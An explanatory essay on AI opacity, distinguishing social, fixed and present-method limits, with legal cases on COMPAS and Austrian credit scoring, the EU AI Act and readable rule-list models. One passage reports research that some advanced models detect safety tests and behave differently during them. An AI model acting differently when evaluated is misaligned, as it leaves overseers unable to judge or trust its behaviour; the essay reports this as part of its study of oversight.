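# Whether limits on human understanding of AI are fixed or social, and how to tell

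## What it means to say people cannot understand an AI system

In writing about artificial intelligence, opacity means that a system is hard for some person or group to understand. Most current AI systems are opaque because of how engineers make them. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, a very large number of numerical settings, until its outputs fit the training data. They do not write the rules the network follows, and they can read every weight and still be unable to say why it rejected one loan application and accepted another.

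Someone who says "nobody can understand this model" may mean that no human ever could, whatever anyone did. Or they may mean that nobody can at present, because a company keeps the model secret, the tools are poor, or no one has paid for the work. If no human ever could understand the model, the only decision left is whether to use it anyway. If secrecy is the obstacle, a court or legislature can remove it. It is easy to give evidence that nobody can understand a model at present and then conclude that nobody ever could.

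### Five things the sentence leaves unsaid

The claim that nobody understands an AI system leaves open who is supposed to understand it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that a system is opaque only to particular agents, never in itself. His example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant from data such as income, age and address. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan, a regulator wants to know whether the program breaks discrimination law, and a developer wants to know which internal variables to change when it performs badly. The applicant can understand nothing about a program that the developer understands well. The agent could also be a research community, whose members can divide up a problem that none of them could master alone.

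The claim also depends on what people are trying to understand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the trained network is opaque but the procedure for training it is not, since students in a first course often have to program that procedure themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) holds that the learning is opaque too, even to researchers with full access to the learning mechanism. The two papers seem to discuss different objects. Someone can know the training procedure by heart and not know how it turned particular data into a particular network. The network's output is another object still, and a reader might follow a mathematical proof the network produced while knowing nothing about the network.

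How much a person can understand about an AI system also depends greatly on their tools, which might be a pencil, software that highlights which parts of an input affected the output, or another AI system to question.

Time also limits how well people can understand an AI system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, replacing the old version before anyone could finish reviewing it. This obstacle is real, but it comes from the release schedule rather than from a fixed limit on human understanding.

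Finally, people apply different standards of understanding. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) reports a very weak one, "tractability", which any working model meets because a computer can run it. Full understanding means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, predict from it and use it in new cases.

Once a speaker fills in all five, one can assess the sentence. "No loan applicant can trace her refusal through ten million weights in an afternoon, unaided" is surely true. "No community of researchers, with any tools and any amount of time, could explain why this network refuses the people it refuses" is a far bolder claim, and the first claim does very little to support it.

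### Three kinds of limit

The useful way to sort these claims is by what would have to change for people to understand.

A *social limit* comes from secrecy, law, incentives, design choices, institutions or education, and people can remove it by changing them. Some writers call it sociological. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the clearest kind of case, in which a model is opaque because access to it is restricted, not because of the model's nature. Social limits can still be hard to remove, since powerful companies may defend their secrets for decades.

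A *fixed limit*, also called a fundamental or absolute limit, is one that no change of people, aids, time, teaching or institutions would remove. Anyone who asserts a fixed limit therefore has to rule out all of those changes, including aids that do not exist yet. Philosophers who defend cognitive closure, the thesis that some truths are beyond what the human mind can grasp, assert a fixed limit.

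Many cases fit neither description. In 1650 nobody could explain why the planets move in ellipses. No change to laws or schools would have supplied the explanation, because the concepts did not exist. Yet the limit was not fixed, since Newton published an explanation in 1687. A limit like this is a *limit of present methods*. It exists because nobody has invented the necessary tools or concepts, and nobody has shown that it is fixed or found a social reform that would remove it on its own.

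Without a separate category for limits of present methods, writers tend to call every limit that reform cannot remove "impossible" to overcome. Wood and Rebera divide opacity into two kinds, "in practice" and "in principle", and say that a system is opaque in principle when no human may be in a position to understand it. The first reason they give is that the underlying mathematics or natural laws may not be "(yet)" known. That limit may be temporary, because people might learn them later. They also list systems that rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was in use. Logging every change would largely solve that problem. Their remaining reason is that a system may have interconnected layers whose meaning humans cannot fully identify. Only this one looks like a candidate for a fixed limit, and they don't argue that nobody ever could identify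 that meaning. A limit of present methods may still turn out to be fixed, so assigning a case to one kind or another takes tests as well as definitions.

### Burrell on secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* contains the best-known classification of opacity in this field. She attributes opacity to deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, or a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over huge numbers of variables and how humans reason.

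Danaher (2016), in *What's happening inside the black box*, describes what it would take to remove two barriers to understanding, secrecy and technical illiteracy. Google conceals how its PageRank algorithm orders search results, partly to keep competitors from copying it and website owners from gaming it. Legislators could change the secrecy laws or appoint auditors to examine the algorithm on the public's behalf. Schools could teach people the technical knowledge they lack, and journalists could explain technical matters to them. Both limits are clearly social.

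The mismatch is harder to classify as fixed or social. Danaher renames it "intrinsic opacity", which later readers could easily take to mean a fixed limit, but his own description is more guarded. He says that humans cannot be made to think like a machine-learning algorithm "at least not yet", and he suggests redesigning the system to do without the opaque mechanism as a remedy. He also applies the term to the tangle that results when large teams patch new code onto old, which is a matter of engineering practice.

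Burrell does not appear to claim that the mismatch is permanent. It would shrink if either the models or people's tools changed. On Danaher's account of her paper, programmers could in principle write machine-learning algorithms whose logic people can follow, but this is difficult because the algorithms have to handle billions or trillions of examples and thousands of properties of the data. Her classification supports only the narrower claim that two social remedies, publishing the code and teaching people to read it, will not be enough. It leaves open whether the remaining difficulty is fixed, a matter of design, or a limit of present methods.

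She also doesn't make clear whom she has in mind. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes her for never defining opacity. The closest she comes is a sentence, quoted in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, about the recipient of an algorithm's decision, who rarely has any concrete sense of how the algorithm reached it. Secrecy and illiteracy are problems for that person, but the mismatch is supposed to trouble experts as well, so she is no longer describing only recipients.

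### Humphreys and the meaning of "impossible"

The strongest-sounding definition is an older one that the philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote about computer simulations rather than AI. These simulations calculate step by step how a model of, say, the climate develops. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether and why the result holds. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X" for X to know them all.

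Whether essential opacity is a fixed limit depends on what "impossible" means in its definition. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider several meanings. If it means logically impossible, almost no process is essentially opaque, because a human checking a trillion steps involves no contradiction. If it means metaphysically impossible, one needs a theory of the knower's essence, and philosophers have disagreed about essences since Aristotle. Physical impossibility depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, in which "impossible" means impossible for a human with finite time, space and mental capacity. On that reading, they agree with Humphreys that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque.

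Zednik, too, reads the impossibility as practical, and he includes money and computing power among the resources it depends on. Oddly, this implies that a larger grant could make an "essentially" opaque system transparent, even though the grant would not change the scientist's nature. Zednik accepts something close to this, since he expects new analytic techniques to make less impossible, though some systems may stay opaque.

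Humphreys's own text mostly supports the practical reading. He says that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand the computations. He also says that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now handle only by simulation. By the definitions above, that opacity is a limit of present methods. Another sentence might have settled the matter, but it is garbled in print. It says that humans cannot in principle see atoms and "neither can humans in principle". Durán and Formanek think that he wrote "principle" once where he meant "practice".

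The old simulation would still contain just as many steps, and the new solution only frees people from having to follow them. But the fixed limit then covers little more than undisputed cases, such as our inability to do a trillion additions by hand in a lifetime.

It is also unclear which steps of a computation are relevant to understanding it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises this as a dilemma for Humphreys. A scientist can know a good deal about every step of a climate simulation if the steps are large units, such as the computed state of the model at each date. If the steps are single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

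Julian Newman goes furthest in treating the limits as social. As Durán and Formanek report his view, which they reject, opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and well-built modular software is not opaque. They answer that good engineering itself hides information, since a programmer uses a module without seeing the details beneath it. This seems to answer Newman only in part, because an engineer who needs those details can often look inside the module. But Newman's remedy has a weakness when applied to neural networks, because nobody designed the weights as modules and tidier programming would leave them as they are.

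Humphreys later turned to such networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes his notion of "representational opacity", which means that the features a network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. The difficulty here is more that people lack concepts for what the steps represent than that there are too many steps. People sometimes acquire new concepts, so this limit looks even less fixed by human nature, although they may not acquire the ones they need.

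### Müller's shallow, standard and deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the question of who can justify a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. Müller describes this as a social limit because it results from the choice of a party in power.

"Standard" opacity also affects experts, but his distinction becomes unclear here. He says that it concerns what experts *can* know, "even after research", but then describes a system that is opaque to both user and programmer, though an expert analyst can overcome the opacity. Opacity that an analyst can overcome is at most a limit of present methods.

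Opacity is "deep" if it "cannot possibly be removed", even by experts making their best efforts. Müller's argument for it concerns data more than models. Suppose that a hospital publishes its patient records with the names removed. Its experts can find out what a given method reveals about the patients, but not what every future method will reveal or what someone will learn by combining the records with another dataset. So they cannot honestly promise that the records are anonymous.

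That is a good argument about the promise, but it doesn't show that people cannot understand how a trained network works, which is how a reader might want to use the phrase. Müller himself describes an exception even for data. Under *differential privacy*, statisticians add calculated noise, for instance by having a randomly chosen half of the respondents give random answers. The aim is to guarantee that no combination of queries leads back to an individual, and the guarantee covers methods nobody has invented yet. Deep opacity may therefore be permanent for a dataset that is already public but avoidable for the next one. Müller says nearly this in his conclusion, where he writes that avoiding standard and deep opacity would demand massive changes in how data scientists work but is "not impossible".

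### Checking an answer and understanding it

All these classifications use the word "knowing", which can mean establishing that an answer is correct or understanding why it is correct. Even in school arithmetic, a pupil can do the first without the second. Suppose she multiplies 347 by 268 on paper, gets 92,996, and then gets the same result on a calculator. She has *verified* the answer, but she may still have no idea why the method works or why each row of her working starts one place further to the left.

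The reason is that 268 is 200 + 60 + 8, so the rows are really 69,400, 20,820 and 2,776. If she understands this, she can tell without the calculator that 347 × 269 is 347 larger than 347 × 268. She can also explain how a classmate who forgot to shift the rows got 5,552. Using the calculator did not teach her any of this. Understanding the method does not guarantee a correct answer either, since someone who knows exactly why it works can still make an addition error.

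Durán and Formanek define opacity in terms of checking. They restate Humphreys's definition so that a process is opaque to people who lack access to the steps of a justification and cannot survey them. They borrow the idea of surveying from debates about mathematical proof, where the standard example is the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and its proof required a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation without surveying it, on grounds such as its past successes and the stability of its results when they vary the assumptions. None of this requires anyone to understand why a particular result came out.

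Beisbart accepts that nobody can check most simulations by hand, but he argues that there is more to their opacity than this. He proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. That difficulty changes with training and tools, so his definition alone doesn't distinguish fixed limits from social ones.

The difference between checking and understanding also weakens the inference from "no one can follow all the steps" to "no one can understand". Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody reading it would recognise turbulence or temperature. A complete record of the steps would not be enough for understanding. Nor is it necessary, because physicists understand a good deal about the temperature of water without tracking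 any molecules. People may therefore understand why a process turns out as it does even when it is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, with far too many steps for anyone to know.

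## Secret scores: a sentencing tool in Wisconsin and a credit score in Austria

Courts in the United States and Europe have had to decide what people may ask to see when a company keeps its method of scoring them secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, wanted to know how a company had rated his risk of committing more crimes. A woman in Austria wanted to know why she had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. In both cases, the scoring company claimed its method was a trade secret.

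### Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report that included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, which rate his risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of offending violently.

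Loomis scored high on all three, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The report given to the trial judge included a warning that the scores were no guide to whether someone should go to prison, or for how long. He still cited the assessment when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

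Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors or turns them into a score. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not check the accuracy of information that a judge had used to sentence him. He could check the inputs, since his report listed 21 questions with their answers, for instance that police had arrested him 12 times, but he couldn't find out how any answer had affected his score.

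Loomis and the state disagreed in court about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that men and women took the same assessment, and that COMPAS then compared each person with a group of the same sex. Someone at Northpointe could presumably have answered the question quickly. The justices ruled without learning the answer, and held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

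Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her objection.

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. They also may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

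The court then required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, which tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores rest on group data, and can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
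- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The trial judge had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight". The justices therefore did not have to decide what Loomis could have demanded if the score had determined his sentence, and instead prohibited using scores that way.

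### What Loomis would still not have known

If Northpointe had handed over everything, Loomis's lawyers would have learned how COMPAS used his sex and which population it compared him with. His expert witness said the trial court did not know the comparison population. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, goes further and argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access, and that trade secrecy is therefore the only real barrier to understanding it.

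That is probably right, but Rost has to infer it because the formula is secret. Part of the evidence is that simple models predict about as well as COMPAS. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts about a prisoner were enough. That level of accuracy therefore doesn't require a complicated formula, though Northpointe's could still be complicated.

To find out whether people with high COMPAS scores in Wisconsin reoffend more often, researchers have to follow people after release, record who reoffends, and compare that with their scores. Publishing the formula would not have answered this question, and researchers could do the study without seeing the formula or understanding how COMPAS makes its predictions. New York had done such a study, but Wisconsin had not. This limit is also social, though the remedy is to fund a study.

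Judges would also have needed to understand what they were reading. Abrahamson quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that most judges are generalists who increasingly face complexities they find hard to understand. Training and expert briefs can help, so her colleagues' decision to refuse Northpointe's brief looks like a mistake, even though the company had an obvious interest in defending its product.

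The warning about group data describes a limit that neither openness nor training would remove. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. With the formula, his lawyer could see why he got his score. But if six in ten people with his answers reoffend, the lawyer could not tell from the formula whether he will be one of the six. Better data might reduce this uncertainty, though some of it may never go away. Even someone who understood COMPAS completely could still have it, because it is uncertainty about what a person will do.

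### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Austrian case began when a mobile operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

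In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The ruling can therefore cover Dun & Bradstreet's scoring, even though Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score and the phone company made the decision.

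Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also included a score that suggested very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month. In October 2019 an Austrian court found the explanation inadequate. The ruling became final, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce it. They said the company had met its obligation, although it had told CK nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Article 15(1)(h) requires. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

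An invented example shows why "equal weighting" was of so little use to her. Say that a company scores people on date of birth, sex and address, gives each a value out of 100, and takes the average. CK gets 90, 80 and 10, so her score is 60, and the pass mark is 65. The weights are indeed equal, but she failed because of the 10 for her address, and she cannot learn that from the weights. An expert appointed by the Vienna court therefore wanted the company to disclose much more:

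- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Luxembourg judges did not adopt this list. They held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company must make the explanation concise and intelligible so that she can exercise her right to contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. They suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal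 data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the company would tell her that she would have passed if her address had earned 25 points instead of 10.

The expert wanted CK to have the formula and the values, while the judges wanted her to have an explanation in plain words. With the formula and the values, she could have checked her score by recalculating it, though perhaps without seeing why an address should matter to a phone company. A plain explanation might have given her a better understanding, but she would have had to trust that it was true, and she had little reason to after what Dun & Bradstreet had already told her.

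The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this gap with its ruling on trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that no country may fix the outcome in advance, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Somebody outside the company can therefore compare the explanation with the calculation, even if CK never sees the formula.

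Going by the judgment's description of the scoring, full disclosure would have removed most of CK's difficulties, because the expert's list of factors, values and intervals suggests a calculation that a patient person could follow. She still would not have known whether people at her address really fail to pay their phone bills, since that depends on payment records, not the formula. Some of the records that would let her check the scoring also contain other people's personal data, and the judges want an authority or court to weigh those people's interests in the same way. She also faced a delay unrelated to the mathematics, as more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg.

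### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) points out that the high-risk class also includes systems that help judges establish facts or apply the law to a case.

Article 13 protects the organisation that uses such a system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks. Under a similar rule, an American court would have had a right to some of the answers that the Wisconsin justices could not get from the lawyers.

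Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, if they believe the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies where a human makes the final choice, as Loomis's judge did.

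Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and court tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. CK's rights under the GDPR already apply.

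Rost considers the scope and enforceability of Article 86 unclear, and notes that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the Act requires. Gültekin-Várkonyi observes that some legal tools follow fixed rules and may not count as AI under current definitions. The Act might therefore not cover a secret score simple enough for anyone to understand if they saw it.

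### Excusing secrecy

A court that treats a social limit as fixed ends up excusing secrecy, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to doing so. In its warnings about COMPAS, the court listed Northpointe's refusal to disclose its method alongside the fact that group data cannot single out an individual, as if both were properties of the tool. A judge can only keep the limits of group data in mind. But Northpointe chose to keep its method secret, and the court could have required disclosure, under seal if necessary, before the score was used. The justices never claimed that COMPAS was beyond human understanding, however, and they expected better tools to replace it.

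Warnings would make more sense if opacity were permanent. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that it is, calling it a structural feature of AI. One reason Tran gives is complexity, since the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Tran argues that programs that explain outputs afterwards do not solve this. Some replace the model with a simpler imitation, which leaves out interactions between the inputs. Others assign each input a share of the result, but they reveal correlations, not causes.

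Tran also argues that competing companies gain from speed and secrecy, and that governments increasingly treat the details of a model as a matter of national security. Even in the EU, Tran writes, Article 78 of the AI Act permits disclosure only when "strictly necessary" and doesn't define the phrase, so firms can use trade secrets to block or delay access. Tran concludes that regulators should stop relying on explanations and turn to audits, certification and clear rules about who is responsible. Drug regulators already work this way. They rely on clinical trials, phased approval and monitoring after sale, and have never required a complete causal account of how a medicine works.

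The comparison with medicines is the strongest part of this argument. Trials protect patients now, even if no one ever discovers how a medicine works, and an audit could protect a borrower in the same way.

But the word "structural" covers obstacles that would have to be removed in quite different ways. Legislators can change commercial incentives, however hard companies resist. The failure of today's explanation programs is evidence for a limit of present methods. Tran calls the opacity "intrinsic" to the models' mathematical complexity, which sounds like a fixed limit, but the evidence offered is again that current methods fall short. One of Tran's own examples is some evidence against a fixed limit. An image model classified huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. Tran uses this to show how differently machines and people classify animals, but someone discovered that the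 model was relying on the snow, and that explanation is easy to understand.

COMPAS is also among Tran's examples of opaque systems. But an argument about networks with a trillion parameters doesn't apply to a score built largely from a person's criminal history. A court would be misapplying the argument if it accepted "AI is structurally opaque" as a reason not to ask for Northpointe's formula.

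### Demanding explanations that nobody has

The opposite mistake is to treat a limit as mere secrecy when it is fixed, or when nobody yet knows how to overcome it. Suppose a lender uses a large neural network, and the law requires it to state the principles the network applied to an applicant. If nobody knows those principles, the lender cannot supply them by being more open. Its staff can run an explanation program, which produces a list of reasons with a percentage beside each. Tran reports that different programs can give contradictory lists for the same output. The lender can then send whichever list looks more respectable. The applicant cannot tell whether the list is accurate, and may spend months disputing what it says about her address when she was rejected for another reason.

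*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022) examines how hard AI decisions are to understand even without secrecy. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, worked through imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs. Even then, they write, experts who examine the code, the trained parameters and the data find it "difficult or impossible" to understand how these combine to form a decision. They do not argue that it is impossible, but their point holds even if it is only difficult, because an accident victim who needs compensation this year gains nothing from an explanation found ten years from now.

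A victim normally has to prove that a product was defective, or its maker negligent, and that this caused the injury. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should ease that burden. Courts could, for instance, presume a defect unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. This would get an injured person compensated without anyone having to understand the robot or invent an explanation. It would do less for CK, who wanted to know the reason for a decision so that she could dispute it.

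Whether the Luxembourg judges made the opposite mistake when they said that complexity is no excuse depends on what explanation they would accept. If a lender need only say how a different input would have changed the result, it can do so truthfully even for a network that nobody understands. It runs the network with CK's real address, runs it again with a different one, and reports what happened. Many different changes might have reversed the refusal, however, and the lender picks which to mention. CK would also not learn why the address mattered. Still, the lender would be reporting a fact about the network, and an auditor could repeat the test. If a company must instead explain the "principles actually applied" more fully, it may be able to offer only a plausible story for such a network. The judges offered the first kind of explanation for profiling like that in CK's case, but did not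 say how far it extends.

Rost tries to avoid both mistakes by matching the remedy to the kind of opacity, drawing on Burrell's distinction between secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers whether disclosure would restore oversight in each. Rost concludes that it would for trade secrets such as Northpointe's. Disclosure would help only partly at the American medical regulator, which has authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, because its reviewers can understand each device but don't have time to keep up with them all. It would also help only partly where standards bodies translate a word like "fairness" into technical specifications, because the translation can depart from what the legislature meant.

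Disclosure fails in Rost's other cases. Nobody can count an AI system's capabilities the way nuclear inspectors count centrifuges, and tests can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that one is absent. Some advanced models detect safety tests, with about 80 per cent accuracy in the research Rost cites, and behave differently during them, so even an evaluator with full access to the weights may not know how the model will act in use. Publishing more documents also does not create an independent judge when AI companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance.

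The case for this approach is that no single remedy works for every problem. Forced disclosure would have given Loomis the reasons for his score, but it would do little about a model that behaves differently when tested. Audits alone would protect the public better from the second problem than from the first, since Loomis would know that the tool had been certified but not why he got his score. Rost acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It consists of one person's ratings of six cases, with only one case to illustrate each kind of opacity.

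A limit is not necessarily fixed just because disclosure would not be enough to remove it. A legislature could appoint an outside regulator to end AI companies' self-regulation, so that limit is as social as Northpointe's trade secret. Rost is right that no institutional reform would supply a way to count capabilities, but a new scientific method might.

Rost's remedies also assume that a company will keep its current system, but it can often choose another. This may be the most sensible way to interpret the Luxembourg judges' refusal to accept complexity as an excuse. A lender that cannot explain its neural network can replace it with a scoring model that people can understand, if that model predicts well enough.

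## Building models that people can read

Many developers expect a readable scoring model to predict less accurately than a neural network. If they are right, people can understand scoring systems only by accepting worse decisions. But if readable models can be just as accurate, much of the opacity in lending and sentencing comes from what developers choose to build.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that this trade-off always exists. Her claim is mainly about structured data, or tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age, income or number of arrests. Once an analyst has prepared such a table properly, she wrote, a deep neural network is often no more accurate than a short list of rules.

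Some of Rudin's evidence came from her own projects. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which helped them find and correct problems in the data. Their most accurate models were simple. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest and told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin and her colleagues instead built a readable model, which did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

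Rudin gives mostly social reasons why developers rarely build such models. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers used a simple public model instead. Readable models also take more skilled work, and researchers now learn deep learning rather than the methods for building them. She proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would make companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task. That alone might achieve a good deal, since a company would have to try building a readable model.

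### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Rudin also worked on a direct test of her claim. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that finds the best short list of if-then rules for a set of data. They gave it records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, the tool that scored Loomis. CORELS produced this model for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

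1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose a defendant is a 22-year-old man with two prior offences. The first rule doesn't apply, because he is over 20. The second does, so the model predicts arrest, whatever else is true of him. His lawyer can see that the prediction would have been different if he were 24 or had only one prior offence. She can argue in court that turning 24 should not make so much difference. She can also see exactly how the model uses his sex, which Loomis's lawyers could not find out about COMPAS.

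| | CORELS rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Age, sex, number of prior offences | More than 130 factors |
| Accuracy in Broward County | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Open to inspection | Yes | No |

Each tool's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Both were wrong about one person in three. Their errors also followed similar patterns across racial groups, so being readable did not make the rule list fairer.

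Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is a modest achievement, because experts designed it by hand and more accurate tools may be available. But Angelino and colleagues found that their rules were also as accurate on these data as more powerful methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to read.

CORELS gives each possible list a score, which is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for every rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. There are far too many lists to try them all, so the program builds them one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates a score that no completed version could beat. If the best list found so far beats that score, the program discards the unfinished list and every extension of it. Once no candidates remain, usually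 within about ten minutes, the program has proved that no other list of this kind does better on the training data.

This proof would be useful even if the best list predicted badly, because researchers would then know that nobody could write a better list of the same kind from the same columns. A different kind of readable model, or a table with better columns, might still succeed.

The rule list also makes data entry errors less likely. Rudin noted that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers in a COMPAS survey, more than half of surveys will contain an error. The figure is about 73 per cent with 130 answers, compared with 3 per cent with three answers. She also concluded from COMPAS's documentation that people could interpret the model if its maker disclosed it, which supports Rost's view that secrecy is the only real barrier.

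Angelino and colleagues warn that their rules predict but do not identify causes. A lawyer who reads the rules can see exactly how the model reached its answer, but she can't learn from them why 22-year-old men with two prior offences get arrested again.

### Why a readable model may exist

Rudin's explanation is that limited data cannot single out one best model, not that the world is simple. If many models fit the data about equally well, a readable one may be among them. Researchers call the full set of these well-fitting models the *Rashomon set*, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman had described the effect earlier.

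*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the best model anyone can find is wrong in 33 per cent of cases, and a court would accept 34 per cent. The set then contains every model that is wrong in 34 per cent of cases or fewer. Two of these models may give different predictions for the same defendant, so a developer who picks one is making a choice that the data don't determine.

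Later work strengthens this argument. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, mathematicians can prove that the set contains a simpler model before anyone has found one. A regulator could then tell a company that a simpler model is worth looking for. According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the set is probably large if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data.

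*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the Rashomon effect to noise, meaning the part of an outcome that no one can predict from the data. When training data is noisy, a complicated model tends to fit accidents that do not recur in new cases, so developers have to restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger share of these simpler models look about equally good.

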